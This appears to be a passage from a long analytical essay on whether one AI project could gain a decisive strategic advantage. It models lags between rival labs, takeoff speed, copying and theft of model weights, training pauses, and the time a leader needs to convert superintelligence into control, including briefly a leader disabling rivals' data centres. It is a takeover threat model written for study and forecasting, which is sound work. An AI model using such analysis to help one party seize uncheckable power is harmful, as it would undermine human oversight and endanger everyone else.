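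| 1 month | 4% | about 25 | 40 times |
| 54 days | 7% | about 14 | 72 times |
| 6 months | 26% | about 4 | 260 times |

The leader's final advantage depends on how steep the capability curve is when the leader reaches the top. A follower who stays 54 days behind starts out 7 percent less capable than the leader, a difference that might be hard to detect on a benchmark, but by the end the leader is 72 times as capable. A six-month lag doesn't meet the condition L > T₂ here, since the final stretch lasts 18 months, but it still produces a 260-fold advantage.

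Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration, and it depends heavily on improvements getting easier. If their difficulty stays constant and the system supplies all the effort, his equation gives exponential growth, and a fixed time lag keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant. If capability doubles every three months, a leader six months ahead is always four times as capable as the follower. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the same distinction for national economies. An economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same exponential rate, but it pulls further ahead if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger.

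*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters believe that once AI does the research, any gap in capability can only grow. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, and Anthropic, which predicted in a pitch to investors that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

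Bostrom's equation supports only part of this. The gap widens, but it closes again once the leader slows near physical limits. If the leader stops at a thousand times its crossover level with a follower six months behind, it would stay more than a hundred times as capable as the follower for about three and a half months, and the follower would catch up after six.

The calculation also assumes that neither project learns from the other and that nothing outside speeds up both on the same date. Kokotajlo made a mistake about this assumption in 2019 and later corrected it.

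### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff, with progress like that of the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that since industrialisation, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have conquered the world. He concluded that in such a takeoff a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, because it would represent as much progress as 30 years used to. Technology companies quite often have leads that long, and he saw a reasonable chance that an AI project could keep one for the few years it needed.

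One objection is that no country managed this during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo replied that a country would have had to keep an entire economy's secrets for decades, whereas an AI company might need to keep its own for only a few years.

Kokotajlo (2021) withdrew the argument about a year and a half later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He explains that he had confused the lead in ideas, which is the number of discoveries that the leader can use and the follower can't, with the lag in calendar time. He had argued that a secretive leader could preserve its lead in ideas, and then treated this as if it preserved the lag.

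Suppose the leader has 12 private ideas and the follower discovers one a month, so the follower is a year behind. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold, the follower finds the same 12 ideas in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 120 private ideas.

Kokotajlo compares rival projects to identical cars joining a motorway one after the other. If the first car enters the slip road three seconds before the second, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, because the first is always going faster, but the lead stays at exactly three seconds. The same happens when every project hoards all its ideas and so speeds up only through its own progress. Bostrom's growth model also gives a constant lag. The lag is constant whatever the shape of the growth curve, even if ideas get easier or harder to find along the way, provided that a project's speed depends only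 on how far it has got.

Now suppose that 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that hits both cars equally and at the same moment, wherever they are on the road. The distance between them grows slightly, but the car behind covers it in much less time. Kokotajlo concludes that, for a project that depends mostly on public discoveries, keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

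We can put numbers on this with a version of his model in which each project finds new ideas at a rate proportional to the ideas it already has. Let p be the share of each project's progress that comes from public ideas, which reach everyone at once. These add equally to both sides, so only the private share widens the difference between them. If the lead is small compared with everything the projects know, then by the time progress is S times as fast,

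lead in ideas = starting lead × S^(1−p)

lag = starting lag × S^(−p)

The second line follows from the first, because the lag is the lead in ideas divided by the pace at which the follower gains them. Starting from today's average lag of 54 days:

| Share of progress that is public | Lead in ideas at 10 times the pace | Lag at 10 times the pace | Lag at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 times as large | 54 days | 54 days |
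| 50% | 3.2 times as large | 17 days | 5 days |
| 70% | twice as large | 11 days | 2 days |
| 90% | 1.3 times as large | 7 days | 21 hours |
| all | unchanged | 5 days | 13 hours |

In every row except the first and last, the lead in ideas grows while the lag shrinks, so two people watching the same race could disagree about whether the leader was pulling away. The 70 percent row roughly matches a case Kokotajlo still takes seriously, in which one company does 30 percent of the strategically important research. He thinks that share would probably be enough to give the company a decisive advantage.

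Gan's model also contains both effects. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. Solving Gan's equations with the values given puts the follower at about 0.36 on the capability index when the leader reaches 1. By then the capability gap has grown elevenfold, while the lag has fallen to a little under five months.

### Why speed alone doesn't favour the leader

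This matters for the original argument because a faster pace also shortens the takeoff. If research becomes ten times as fast, the takeoff time T falls to a tenth. If all progress is public, the lag L also falls to a tenth, so the ratio between them stays the same. A one-year takeoff with a two-month lag becomes a five-week takeoff with a six-day lag, and the takeoffs overlap by the same proportion.

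More generally, if research becomes S times faster and a share p of progress is public, the ratio of the lag L to the takeoff time T rises by the same factor as the lead in ideas, S^(1−p). Chan and colleagues' central values gave a takeoff of 17 months to reach a tenfold pace of progress. With that takeoff and a lag of 54 days, research has to become about ten times faster for the lag to outlast the takeoff if all progress is private, about 90 times faster if half is public, and over six billion times faster if 90 percent is public. In the last case, faster research will never be enough by itself for the leader to finish alone.

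Bostrom's argument therefore depends on lags between projects staying long as the takeoff gets shorter. Historical lags come from projects in which people did all the research, but he compares them with a takeoff in which machines do most of it. If AI had already made everyone's research a hundred times faster before any system reached the human baseline, and all progress were public, the Cold War average lag of 25.7 months would correspond to less than eight days.

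One reader of Kokotajlo's correction asked whether the power to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lag. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and that he would like to see a model of this. If the reader is right, a leader with a growing lead in ideas becomes more dangerous even as the lag shrinks to days, though it would have less time to act before the follower reached the leader's present level.

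### Which delays would shrink

So far the calculations have treated every delay as research that AI could speed up. Real lags also come from unfinished buildings, late deliveries and slow decisions, and some parts of a takeoff won't speed up either. Suppose that at today's pace a takeoff would last 20 months and the follower is eight months behind, and that research then becomes ten times as fast for both projects:

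| What doesn't speed up | Takeoff before | Lag before | Takeoff after | Lag after | Does the leader finish alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 20 months | 8 months | 2 months | 0.8 months | no |
| 2 months of the lag | 20 months | 8 months | 2 months | 2.6 months | yes |
| 2 months of the lag and a 3-month training run | 23 months | 8 months | 5 months | 2.6 months | no |

At very high speeds, the research part of both the takeoff time T and the lag L becomes negligible. The leader then finishes its takeoff before any rival begins one if the fixed part of L is longer than the fixed part of T.

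AI would speed up research labour more than anything else. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all the research, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. A lag that comes from the leader having better programmers or having tested more ideas would therefore shrink quickly if the follower's AI systems were nearly as good.

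A shortage of chips or electricity would last much longer. If a follower needs a data centre that is still a year from completion, faster software research won't speed up construction, and the leader might complete a software-driven takeoff in the meantime. This is probably the best argument for expecting the lag to stay long while the takeoff shortens. It applies more to a country that can't buy enough chips than to the largest American companies, which already have enormous data centres.

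Growth in computing power can also shorten a lag. Gan considers a pause in which two countries agree to stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The leader's advantage in capability stays fixed, but the time the follower would need to close it shrinks. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. A follower that is six months behind and has as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months if it restarted on the first day.

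Three-month training runs would slow the takeoff, so a follower two months behind would probably start its own before the leader finished. Spending a month on safety checks for each new system would also lengthen the leader's takeoff, and a less careful follower may skip those checks.

Human decisions would probably slow the follower more than the leader. A follower may wait for the leader to succeed before committing fully, as Stalin did, and AI wouldn't necessarily make a government or a company board decide any faster. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking. Bostrom thinks a system that looks promising would attract more researchers and money, both to the leading project and to its competitors. If the takeoff lasts years, the new competitors might catch up.

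Kokotajlo lists other things that could lengthen a lead. The front-runner attracts talent and investors more easily, learns from having more users, and can lobby for regulations that keep newcomers out. He thinks these advantages would have to be very strong to outweigh the automatic shortening of the lag.

### Does copying keep pace with research?

Followers also catch up by copying, and much of the disagreement is about whether copying would speed up as much as research. A commenter on Kokotajlo's correction suggested that it wouldn't, since leaks and spying depend on people and institutions. If research becomes much faster while the rate of leaks stays roughly constant, a project can accumulate more secrets before they leak. Kokotajlo replied that he'd had something like this in mind in 2019. He now thought it would definitely matter, but was unsure whether it would be enough to offset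 the shrinking lag. He still guessed that a decisive advantage was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier accelerations.

In Gan's equations, the effect of faster research on the leader's advantage depends on whether copying speeds up too. In the constant-speed version, copying closes about 13 percent of the capability gap each month and provides about 80 percent of the follower's progress. If both projects advance at the same pace, the follower's lag is 80 divided by 13, or about six months. If all research becomes ten times as fast while copying still closes 13 percent of the gap a month, the lag eventually settles at six months again, but the gap is ten times as large. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the gap stays the same and the lag falls to about 18 days.

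The lag would take several months to settle after such a change, so a very short takeoff might end before then. Gan also assumes that a wider gap always makes copying faster, because there is more to copy. Bostrom doubts this. He compares the follower to a racing cyclist who has fallen too far behind for the riders ahead to shelter him from the wind. A leader might move to a technology so advanced that the follower couldn't use its latest discoveries even if it saw them.

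Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson debated the same question in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* in 2025. Kokotajlo said that reverse-engineering a foreign product would take about as long as it does now, even if the country that designed it was progressing 100 times as fast as normal. Davidson couldn't see why copying would speed up less than inventing, since a copier starts with clues and would have AI to help.

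Davidson and Kokotajlo were imagining different followers. Davidson was thinking of two sides with similarly capable AI, and Kokotajlo agreed that copying might then be almost 100 times as fast. But Kokotajlo was thinking of a follower with no superintelligent AI, or with systems six months behind. Davidson estimated that in a very fast software takeoff, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times more researchers who think four times as fast and are also much smarter. He accepted that a follower might then copy too slowly to keep up, though he expected its AI to be about as good as the leader's once software progress levelled off.

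This makes the size of the starting lag important. A follower a few days behind has nearly the same AI as the leader and can copy at nearly the same speed, so its lag may stay short. A follower six months behind has to copy with much weaker tools, and by the time it works out how the leader made something, the leader has probably replaced it.

### Sudden or gradual acceleration

A fast takeoff would help the leader most if the acceleration began suddenly, inside one project, after its system reached the human baseline. Until then every project would be working at an ordinary pace, so the leader would have an ordinary lead of months or years, and its takeoff would finish before a rival reached the same baseline. Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff mostly describe this situation. He imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads far faster, and so masters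 the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He also points out that a project whose system had just reached human level could buy far more computing power and run many more copies.

Those reserves look smaller now than they did in 2014. Chan and colleagues note that AI progress has relied heavily on data from the internet, so today's systems have already been trained on much of the material that Bostrom imagined an AI reading during the takeoff. The leading companies also train and run their models in some of the world's largest data centres, so any one of them would find it hard to multiply its computing power by a thousand in a week. A company could still find a much better algorithm and keep it secret, which would speed up its own progress but not its rivals', as Bostrom had in mind.

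AI has begun to speed up research at several companies before any system has reached the human baseline. It's hard to say how much of that acceleration is shared. Each company uses its own best models internally, which speeds up its own research. But the companies also read the same papers, hire from the same pool of people and buy from the same chip makers. If the shared part is large, the lags between companies should be getting shorter as progress speeds up.

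The record so far is only loosely consistent with that. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 lasted 352 days from March 2023, while the average lag since September 2024 has been 54 days. Over roughly the same period, the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete fell from about seven months to about three. Even if all progress were public, that speed-up would only have cut a 352-day lag to about 150 days. The rest of the fall must have other causes, such as more serious rivals or better copying. The lags since September 2024 also show no clear trend.

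## Could rivals share, copy or steal the leader's progress?

Bostrom's argument depends on the takeoff happening inside one project while the others continue at roughly their old pace. Few technologies have developed like that. Companies sell what they invent, researchers publish and change jobs, and spies steal secrets. If enough of the leader's progress reaches its rivals during the takeoff, they will speed up too, and some may start their own takeoffs.

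### Hanson's case against a local takeoff

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. They disagreed about whether "foom", their word for an AI improving itself very quickly, would be local, meaning confined to one project, or would involve the whole world.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds tools useful for improving one another, spends millions on them and keeps the improvements to itself. It plans to continue in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

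The nearest real case to a fast takeoff that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's project. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before almost anyone else, and his team used its own tools to make better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

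Hanson also noted that farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no single group kept either one to itself. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily than it had in earlier transitions, such as the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. He expects the next jump in growth to be worldwide too, unless AI projects can keep their knowledge from each other almost as completely as humans kept theirs from chimpanzees.

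Hanson raised the same objection to Bostrom's book when it came out in 2014. He argued that a project with a tiny share of the world's resources would have to go, within weeks, from losing to one person with ordinary tools to overpowering everyone. Those ordinary tools include all the other software on sale. Better software helps people write better software, but it also helps people outside the project. Hanson could not see what would let one project innovate faster than the rest of the world. A project could isolate itself to stop others from building on its work, but it would then lose the revenue it needed to grow.

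A small calculation shows how much depends on the outsiders' share of the feedback. Suppose a project does a thousandth of the world's software research, and its discoveries make its own researchers m times as productive. Everyone else becomes m^k times as productive, where k is 0 if the feedback stays inside the project and 1 if it works equally well outside. The project out-researches the rest of the world when

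m^(1−k) > 999

If k is 0, the project needs a thousandfold improvement. If k is 0.5, it needs a millionfold improvement, and if k is 0.9, it needs a factor of about 10^30. If k is 1, no improvement is enough. Hanson's case therefore requires only that outsiders benefit nearly as much as the project does.

He compared belief in a local takeoff to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith building an industry in his workshop and then using it to threaten the town. Industry turned out to be spread over thousands of places and inventions. The comparison looks weaker now, because training combines the results of thousands of small improvements in one set of weights, which one company can own. But a rival can also copy those weights, which was not possible with a whole region's industry.

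### What Yudkowsky replied

Hanson listed factors that make the winner of a competition more or less dominant. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added some of his own, the most important being "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further improvement. He thought this largely explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. The mouse made Engelbart's programmers a little quicker but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the system doing the designing.

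Yudkowsky compared the difference to that between setting aside the interest from a bond and reinvesting it. At 10 percent interest, £100 grows to £600 over 50 years if the owner sets the interest aside, and to about £11,700 if the owner reinvests it. Hanson answered that economies are already full of such feedback loops, but that they rarely cause explosive growth because people use up the easy improvements first. For instance, cheaper transport lets regions specialise, and some of them specialise in making transport cheaper. Yudkowsky thought that much of the slowing in human economies came from bad incentives, unwieldy organisations and regulation, which wouldn't affect a single mind.

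That exchange is mostly about speed, but Yudkowsky also gave two reasons to expect the burst to stay in one place. The first was that AI projects with different values, each hoping to be first to an enormous prize, would be more secretive than Engelbart, who was happy to show other scientists his mouse. The second was that a computer, unlike a design, can't be used by any number of people at once. The first AI to take over the internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against later AIs.

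The second point is stronger than the first, since people have a poor record of keeping secrets. Recursive self-improvement favours the leader only if rivals lack it. If three companies have systems that can improve themselves, improvement compounds for all three, and a company two months ahead is in much the same position as before. Katja Grace makes the related point, in the discussion under her guide, that before the crossover most of the leading system's improvement comes from outside it, so the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast.

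A good reply to this is that work done elsewhere may not help the leader's system. Bostrom's crossover inequality counts only the outside effort that improves the system in question. A new chip or a published algorithm may help every AI project, but the many small repairs a company makes to its own private model help nobody else. So even if the outside world works very hard, it and the leader could contribute little to each other. Hanson's k would then be low, at least for a while.

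### Selling and hoarding

Paul Christiano used economics to reach a conclusion close to Hanson's. In his 2014 note, he argued that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because it is worth more when more people use it. War makes sharing riskier, since it may help the enemy, but allies still share with each other until only a handful of competing factions remain.

His estimate that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity follows from the same reasoning. That gain would let the team do ten trillion dollars' worth of work, which he called a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. But the gain needed depends on the budget, and a project that spent 100 billion dollars a year would need only a hundredfold gain to do the same amount of work.

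One reader objected that an AI project could steal what it needed instead of producing it. Christiano replied that the project would then have to be better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm was to get away with taking everyone else's. He took more seriously the possibility of a sudden change in what is valuable. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if AI research ability suddenly became most of what mattered. The change would have to be a surprise, because investors and governments who saw it coming would have bought their own share beforehand.

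Christiano and Kokotajlo continued the argument in a 2019 discussion of Kokotajlo's essay on soft takeoffs. Christiano said that a project needs chips, power and other people's private inventions, and pays for them by selling its own. Projects that traded would therefore progress radically faster than any project that kept its technology in-house. A project that owned more computing power than everybody else combined would already have to account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and he would call a project of that size a coalition of states.

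Kokotajlo answered that AI companies can operate for years on investors' money, and a few years might be all they need. Christiano's argument is probably right over a decade, but a two-month takeoff might be over before investors demanded a profit.

Another commenter pointed out that a company can let customers use an AI system over the internet without showing them how it works, just as Google lets people search without publishing its ranking methods. That weakens Christiano's dilemma considerably, since the company keeps both its income and its secrets. But rivals could also be customers. They could use the service to speed up their own research unless the company prevented it, and they could train their systems on its answers. If the company keeps its best system off the market to avoid this, it gives up the income from that system. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has modelled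 a contest between two economies that can differ separately in the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it and how much hardware they have. A project that keeps its best system to itself could have better technology than its rivals but use it less intensively and have less hardware.

Governments can avoid much of this difficulty because they can tax. Kokotajlo suggested that a state could let its economy grow on publicly available AI and spend the tax revenue on a project that shares nothing. Christiano agreed that a major power might well gain a large enough technological lead to win a war easily, and that faster progress would let it do so sooner. His objection is therefore mainly to the claim that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

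The other states could respond by pooling their research, though Kokotajlo doubted that they would manage it well. Secrets could leak from any of the thousands of laboratories in such a coalition, so the lone project would learn more from the coalition than the coalition would learn from it.

### Is the case for a fast takeoff circular?

Sharing matters less if the takeoff lasts only a few days, because there would be no time for it. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, argues that Bostrom never gives an independent reason to expect such a short takeoff. According to Fodor, each of Bostrom's arguments describes something that would make the takeoff fast only if some crucial part of the process were already fast. The table lists the arguments and Fodor's objection to each. The last column covers whether a close rival would have the same advantage, which Fodor doesn't address.

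| Bostrom's reason for a fast takeoff | What Fodor thinks it assumes | Would a close rival have it too? |
|---|---|---|
| A lagging part of the system passes a threshold and lifts the whole | That part improves within hours or days | Only if its own version is near the threshold |
| The step from a dull person to a genius is small | AI takes small steps quickly | Yes, if its system is almost as capable |
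| A new system can read huge amounts of stored material | Someone already knows how to build a system that only needs to read | Yes, where the material is public |
| Spare hardware is waiting | Developers left good hardware unused | Yes, if it has similar data centres |
| One missing idea is holding everyone back | A single idea is enough | Not until it finds or steals the idea |

The charge of circularity fits the first three reasons better than the last two, spare hardware and missing ideas. Fodor's main objection to those two is that they are implausible. Researchers with a promising system would already be running it on the best machines they could get, and human intelligence seems too complicated for one missing idea to be the only obstacle.

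The threshold argument is the clearest case. Suppose a system's score is the higher of its two parts' scores. One part stays at 100, while the other starts at 1 and doubles every month. The system's score stays at 100 for more than six months and then starts doubling every month, which would astonish anyone who had watched only that score. But the system would still take another ten months to become a thousand times better, because the second part only ever doubles once a month. The threshold explains why a takeoff might begin without warning, but Fodor is right that it doesn't explain why one would be over in a week.

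A reader of Fodor's essay defended the argument about small steps as at least weak evidence, because shorter distances tend to take less time to cross, even though distance isn't the same as time. The reader added that AI has often gone from worse than people to better than people at a narrow task quite quickly.

Fodor also gives positive reasons for a slower takeoff. Engineers would have to get many specialised parts to work together by trial and error, and extra processors don't help much with a calculation whose steps have to follow one another. Most importantly, no scientific project has ever gone from clearly subhuman to clearly superhuman ability in days, and until superintelligence exists, only minds of human ability are available to build it. This last argument now looks weaker than the others, because AIs of human ability could far outnumber human researchers. Chan and colleagues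 estimate that OpenAI's computers could already run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though even that many couldn't speed up a calculation that has to go one step at a time.

If Fodor is right, Bostrom's conclusion about fast takeoffs still follows from its premises, but there is little reason to think it will apply. Only one of the five advantages in the table, the missing idea, clearly separates a leader from a rival with similar data centres and a nearly equal system. A takeoff confined to one project is most plausible if the last step depends on something the leader knows and can keep secret.

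### Why rivals start close together

Hanson's list of what makes winners dominant also helps explain why the leading AI companies are usually so close. Winners pull further ahead when a product depends on a few crucial design choices, when past success brings more resources, or when the law stops competitors from sharing. Their lead shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms depend on each other for supplies. AI has factors of both kinds, but several of those that keep rivals close are unusually strong.

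Chips may be the most important thing rivals share. Hanson thought that hardware drives most progress in software, since good ideas are often available long before computers are cheap enough to run them. Two companies that buy the same new chip can then put the same old idea into practice within months of each other, even without communicating. A competitor that can't buy the chip has to wait, even if it already knows the idea.

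Publication spreads ideas, as it did among physicists in 1939. Staff who leave a laboratory can also take its secrets with them. Even without taking any documents, an engineer who moves to a competitor could save it months by knowing which expensive experiments failed.

Rivals also learn from seeing that a result is possible. A team that doesn't know which method will work may divide its effort among five, and can drop four once a competitor succeeds with the fifth. Even an announcement with no technical detail shows that the problem has a solution and that somebody could afford it.

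These influences mostly operate over the months or years before a takeoff. Nobody could recruit the leader's engineers or install a new generation of chips during a five-day takeoff. They help determine how far behind the follower is when the leader's takeoff begins. If they have kept two companies within a few days of each other, the follower won't need to copy anything once the leader has started.

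### Stealing the finished system

Theft is the main exception, because it could work within days. Whoever copies a trained model's weights has the finished product, whereas the atomic spies could carry away only drawings. One reader of Katja Grace's guide wrote that a country breaking away from a shared nuclear project has to build reactors and find fissile material, while one breaking away from a shared AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives.

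If the leader's system reached the human baseline on the first of the month, and a thief copied it on the third and had it running by the eighth, the lag would be one week, whether the thief had been two months or five years behind. The leader would still finish alone if its takeoff lasted five days, but not if it lasted three weeks.

Bostrom's claim is about independent projects, so theft wouldn't strictly refute it. But theft would make the claim less useful, because people who worry about a single project gaining control want to know whether anyone else will have a comparable system, however they got it.

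People disagree about how much a rival could do with stolen code. The same reader asked why a rival with the leader's code couldn't run it as soon as it saw the leader doing so. Another reader replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computers. In 2019 one of Kokotajlo's readers doubted that a slower team could learn within a few months to use stolen source code as skilfully as the people who wrote it. Another thought that AI would speed up this kind of learning along with everything else.

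These arguments apply much better to code than to weights. A thief with only the training code still has to collect the data and train a model, and a large training run can take three months or more. A follower two months behind might do better to finish its own system. Stolen weights need no training, but the thief needs engineers to get them running and skills that the files don't contain to improve them further. Those skills belong mostly to the leader's staff until the crossover, when the system begins doing most of the work of improvement itself. A thief who steals the weights after that also gets most of the ability to improve them.

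A thief would still need computers. Another of Kokotajlo's readers compared the situation to the age of battleships, when a better design gave a country only a brief advantage because every rival with enough shipyards switched to it. The model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* gives an idea of how much the shipyards matter. In it, four times as much computing power for research only doubles the pace of progress. Suppose a thief copies the leader's system at the very start of Gan's 18-month takeoff, learns nothing more from the leader, and expands its computing power at the same rate. Solving the equations gives:

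| Thief's computing power | Length of thief's takeoff | Thief's level when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| same as the leader's | 18 months | 1 |
| a quarter | 27 months | 0.26 |
| a tenth | 33 months | 0.15 |
| a hundredth | 51 months | 0.04 |

The levels are on Gan's index of capability, which goes from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. In every row, the thief's own takeoff is under way throughout the leader's, so the first-cut argument fails. But a thief with a quarter of the leader's computing power starts with no lag and then falls behind, getting only about a quarter of the way up the index by the time the leader finishes.

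A rival that stole the leader's work every month would never be much more than a month behind, provided it had enough computers to run what it took. The leader's security therefore matters throughout the takeoff, and one successful theft near the end could undo much of the benefit of earlier secrecy. Large states and companies are better placed to gain from theft than small groups of hackers, because few others have enough computers to use the most advanced systems.

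### When the leader stops

The leader can also lose its lead by pausing its own training. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In late September it announced a broader pause in training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

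Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much time the company lost to the August pause. If the pause delayed GPT-6 Astra by the full two weeks, OpenAI would otherwise have released it 12 days before Claude Fable 5.1 instead of two days after. But the pause may have affected only later models, and staff can do other useful work while a training run is on hold.

The effect on Bostrom's comparison is simple if the follower keeps working at its usual pace. With a pause of length P, the leader finishes alone only if

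L > T + P

With a lag of 54 days and a takeoff of 35, the leader would finish 19 days before the follower started. If only the leader paused, a two-week pause would cut that margin to five days, and a three-week pause would let the follower start before the leader had finished. The effect is the same whether the leader pauses just before the takeoff or in the middle of it. If both projects pause for the same time before either takeoff begins, the margin stays at 19 days.

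This assumes that the follower's pace has nothing to do with the leader's. Gan considers a follower that gets part of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so that its speed is

a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of that gap that the follower closes each month by copying. While the leader stands still the gap narrows, which leaves less and less to copy. The follower's own research has to do the rest, and the time it takes to draw level is

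catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a

G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying at that moment to its progress from its own research. A follower that copies nothing takes exactly as long to catch up as its lag, so one that is six months behind catches up in six months. If u is 3.9, copying initially supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, and a six-month lag takes 12 months to close. The follower closes about 41 percent of the gap in the first three of those months, and only about 12 percent in the last three.

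A leader loses less of its lead by pausing if its rival mostly imitates it. This is encouraging for a country whose rival depends on its discoveries, but less so for companies of equal strength. Under Gan's formula for a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing, a company 54 days behind would catch a halted leader in about 49 days. The catch-up takes slightly less than 54 days because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. A complete two-week halt would use up nearly 30 percent of those 49 days.

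Gan inferred the figure of 80 percent, rather than measuring it, from the 12-month catch-up time and a lag of four to eight months, both taken from proposals by the AI Futures Project. A lag of four months implies that copying provides 94 percent of the follower's progress, and a lag of eight implies 58 percent. Without better evidence on how much followers copy, the model is more useful for showing why imitators slow down than for predicting when one would arrive.

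A leader could slow down rather than stop. In the simple version of the model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is about a fifth of the leader's previous speed when u is 3.9. Slowing down still narrows the gap. If the leader drops to half speed, the gap eventually settles at about 37 percent of its former size, and the leader could no longer pause for as long without being overtaken.

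The leader could also try to slow the follower. In Gan's fuller model, with growing computing power, the follower catches up in 12 months. Better security that halved the rate of copying would extend this to 14.9 months, and restrictions that cut the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would extend it to 13.5. Gan doesn't estimate how hard either would be to achieve.

If both sides agree to pause, each has to worry that the other will restart in secret. In Gan's example, an agreement can hold only while each country would have at least about seven months to respond to a secret restart. With less time, the inspections needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement was worth. A follower six months behind with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not begin. Halving the cost of inspections would reduce the time needed to about three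 and a half months, which would make an agreement possible in that case, but not between two equally equipped projects 54 days apart. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so the exact limits mean little, but near equals have less time to catch each other cheating.

A leader that pauses long enough to be overtaken may still finish first. In one of Gan's cases, the leader pauses for three years at the start of its takeoff while the follower secretly continues. The follower catches up after 12 months and moves ahead. But it then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. Meanwhile, the leader keeps accumulating chips. When it restarts, it completes its takeoff in less than four months and finishes first, although by then the follower's takeoff has been under way for more than two years.

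## Would finishing without a rival give the leader control?

A project that completed its takeoff before anyone else had begun would have a system that could out-think all of humanity. But it would have much the same buildings, money and legal powers as before, and other countries would still have their armies. Bostrom thought a project in control of the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. Comparing the length of the takeoff with the lag between projects can't show that he was right, because the comparison covers only the period before the takeoff ends.

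### The time it takes to turn ability into power

The missing quantity is the conversion time, C. This is the calendar time between the end of the leader's takeoff and the point at which nobody else can resist it. The leader gains control at T + C. If the follower's takeoff takes as long as the leader's, the follower reaches strong superintelligence at L + T. The leader therefore gains control first if

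T + C < L + T, which simplifies to C < L

If both projects' takeoffs take equally long, their length doesn't affect whether the leader can make use of its system before the follower catches up. A leader that needs two years to do this isn't safe with a one-year lead, even if its takeoff was instantaneous. A government could also step in before the follower catches up. If it does so at time S, counted from the start of the leader's takeoff, then the length of that takeoff (T) plus the time the leader needs to make use of its system (C) must also be less than S.

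Suppose a takeoff lasts one month and the follower starts six months after the leader. If the leader needs two months to turn superintelligence into control, it is in control at month 3, three months before the follower starts. If it needs a year, it isn't in control until month 13. The follower finishes its own takeoff at month 7, so for the next six months there are two superintelligences and neither project controls the world. Governments also have 13 months to react instead of three. The first-cut argument applies equally to both cases, because in both the leader finishes its takeoff before the follower starts.

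The exponential curves used earlier give the chance that the lag is longer than the conversion time:

| Conversion time | With Cold War lags | With recent lags between AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 98% | 77% |
| 2 months | 93% | 32% |
| 6 months | 79% | 3% |
| 1 year | 63% | 0.1% |

These chances don't account for governments, which makes them too high. They also assume that a follower equals the leader as soon as it finishes, which makes them too low if the leader is still improving quickly.

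The leader may not need to control everything at once. If it can disable the follower's data centres within a few weeks, the follower stops catching up and the leader can take longer to gain control of everything else. Bostrom imagines a leader doing this, but such an attack is also likely to make governments intervene.

### Four years alone with the bomb

The United States was the only nuclear power for 49 months but did not come to rule the world, partly because it had very few bombs for most of that time. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a history of the monopoly years, gives the stockpile as two warheads in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

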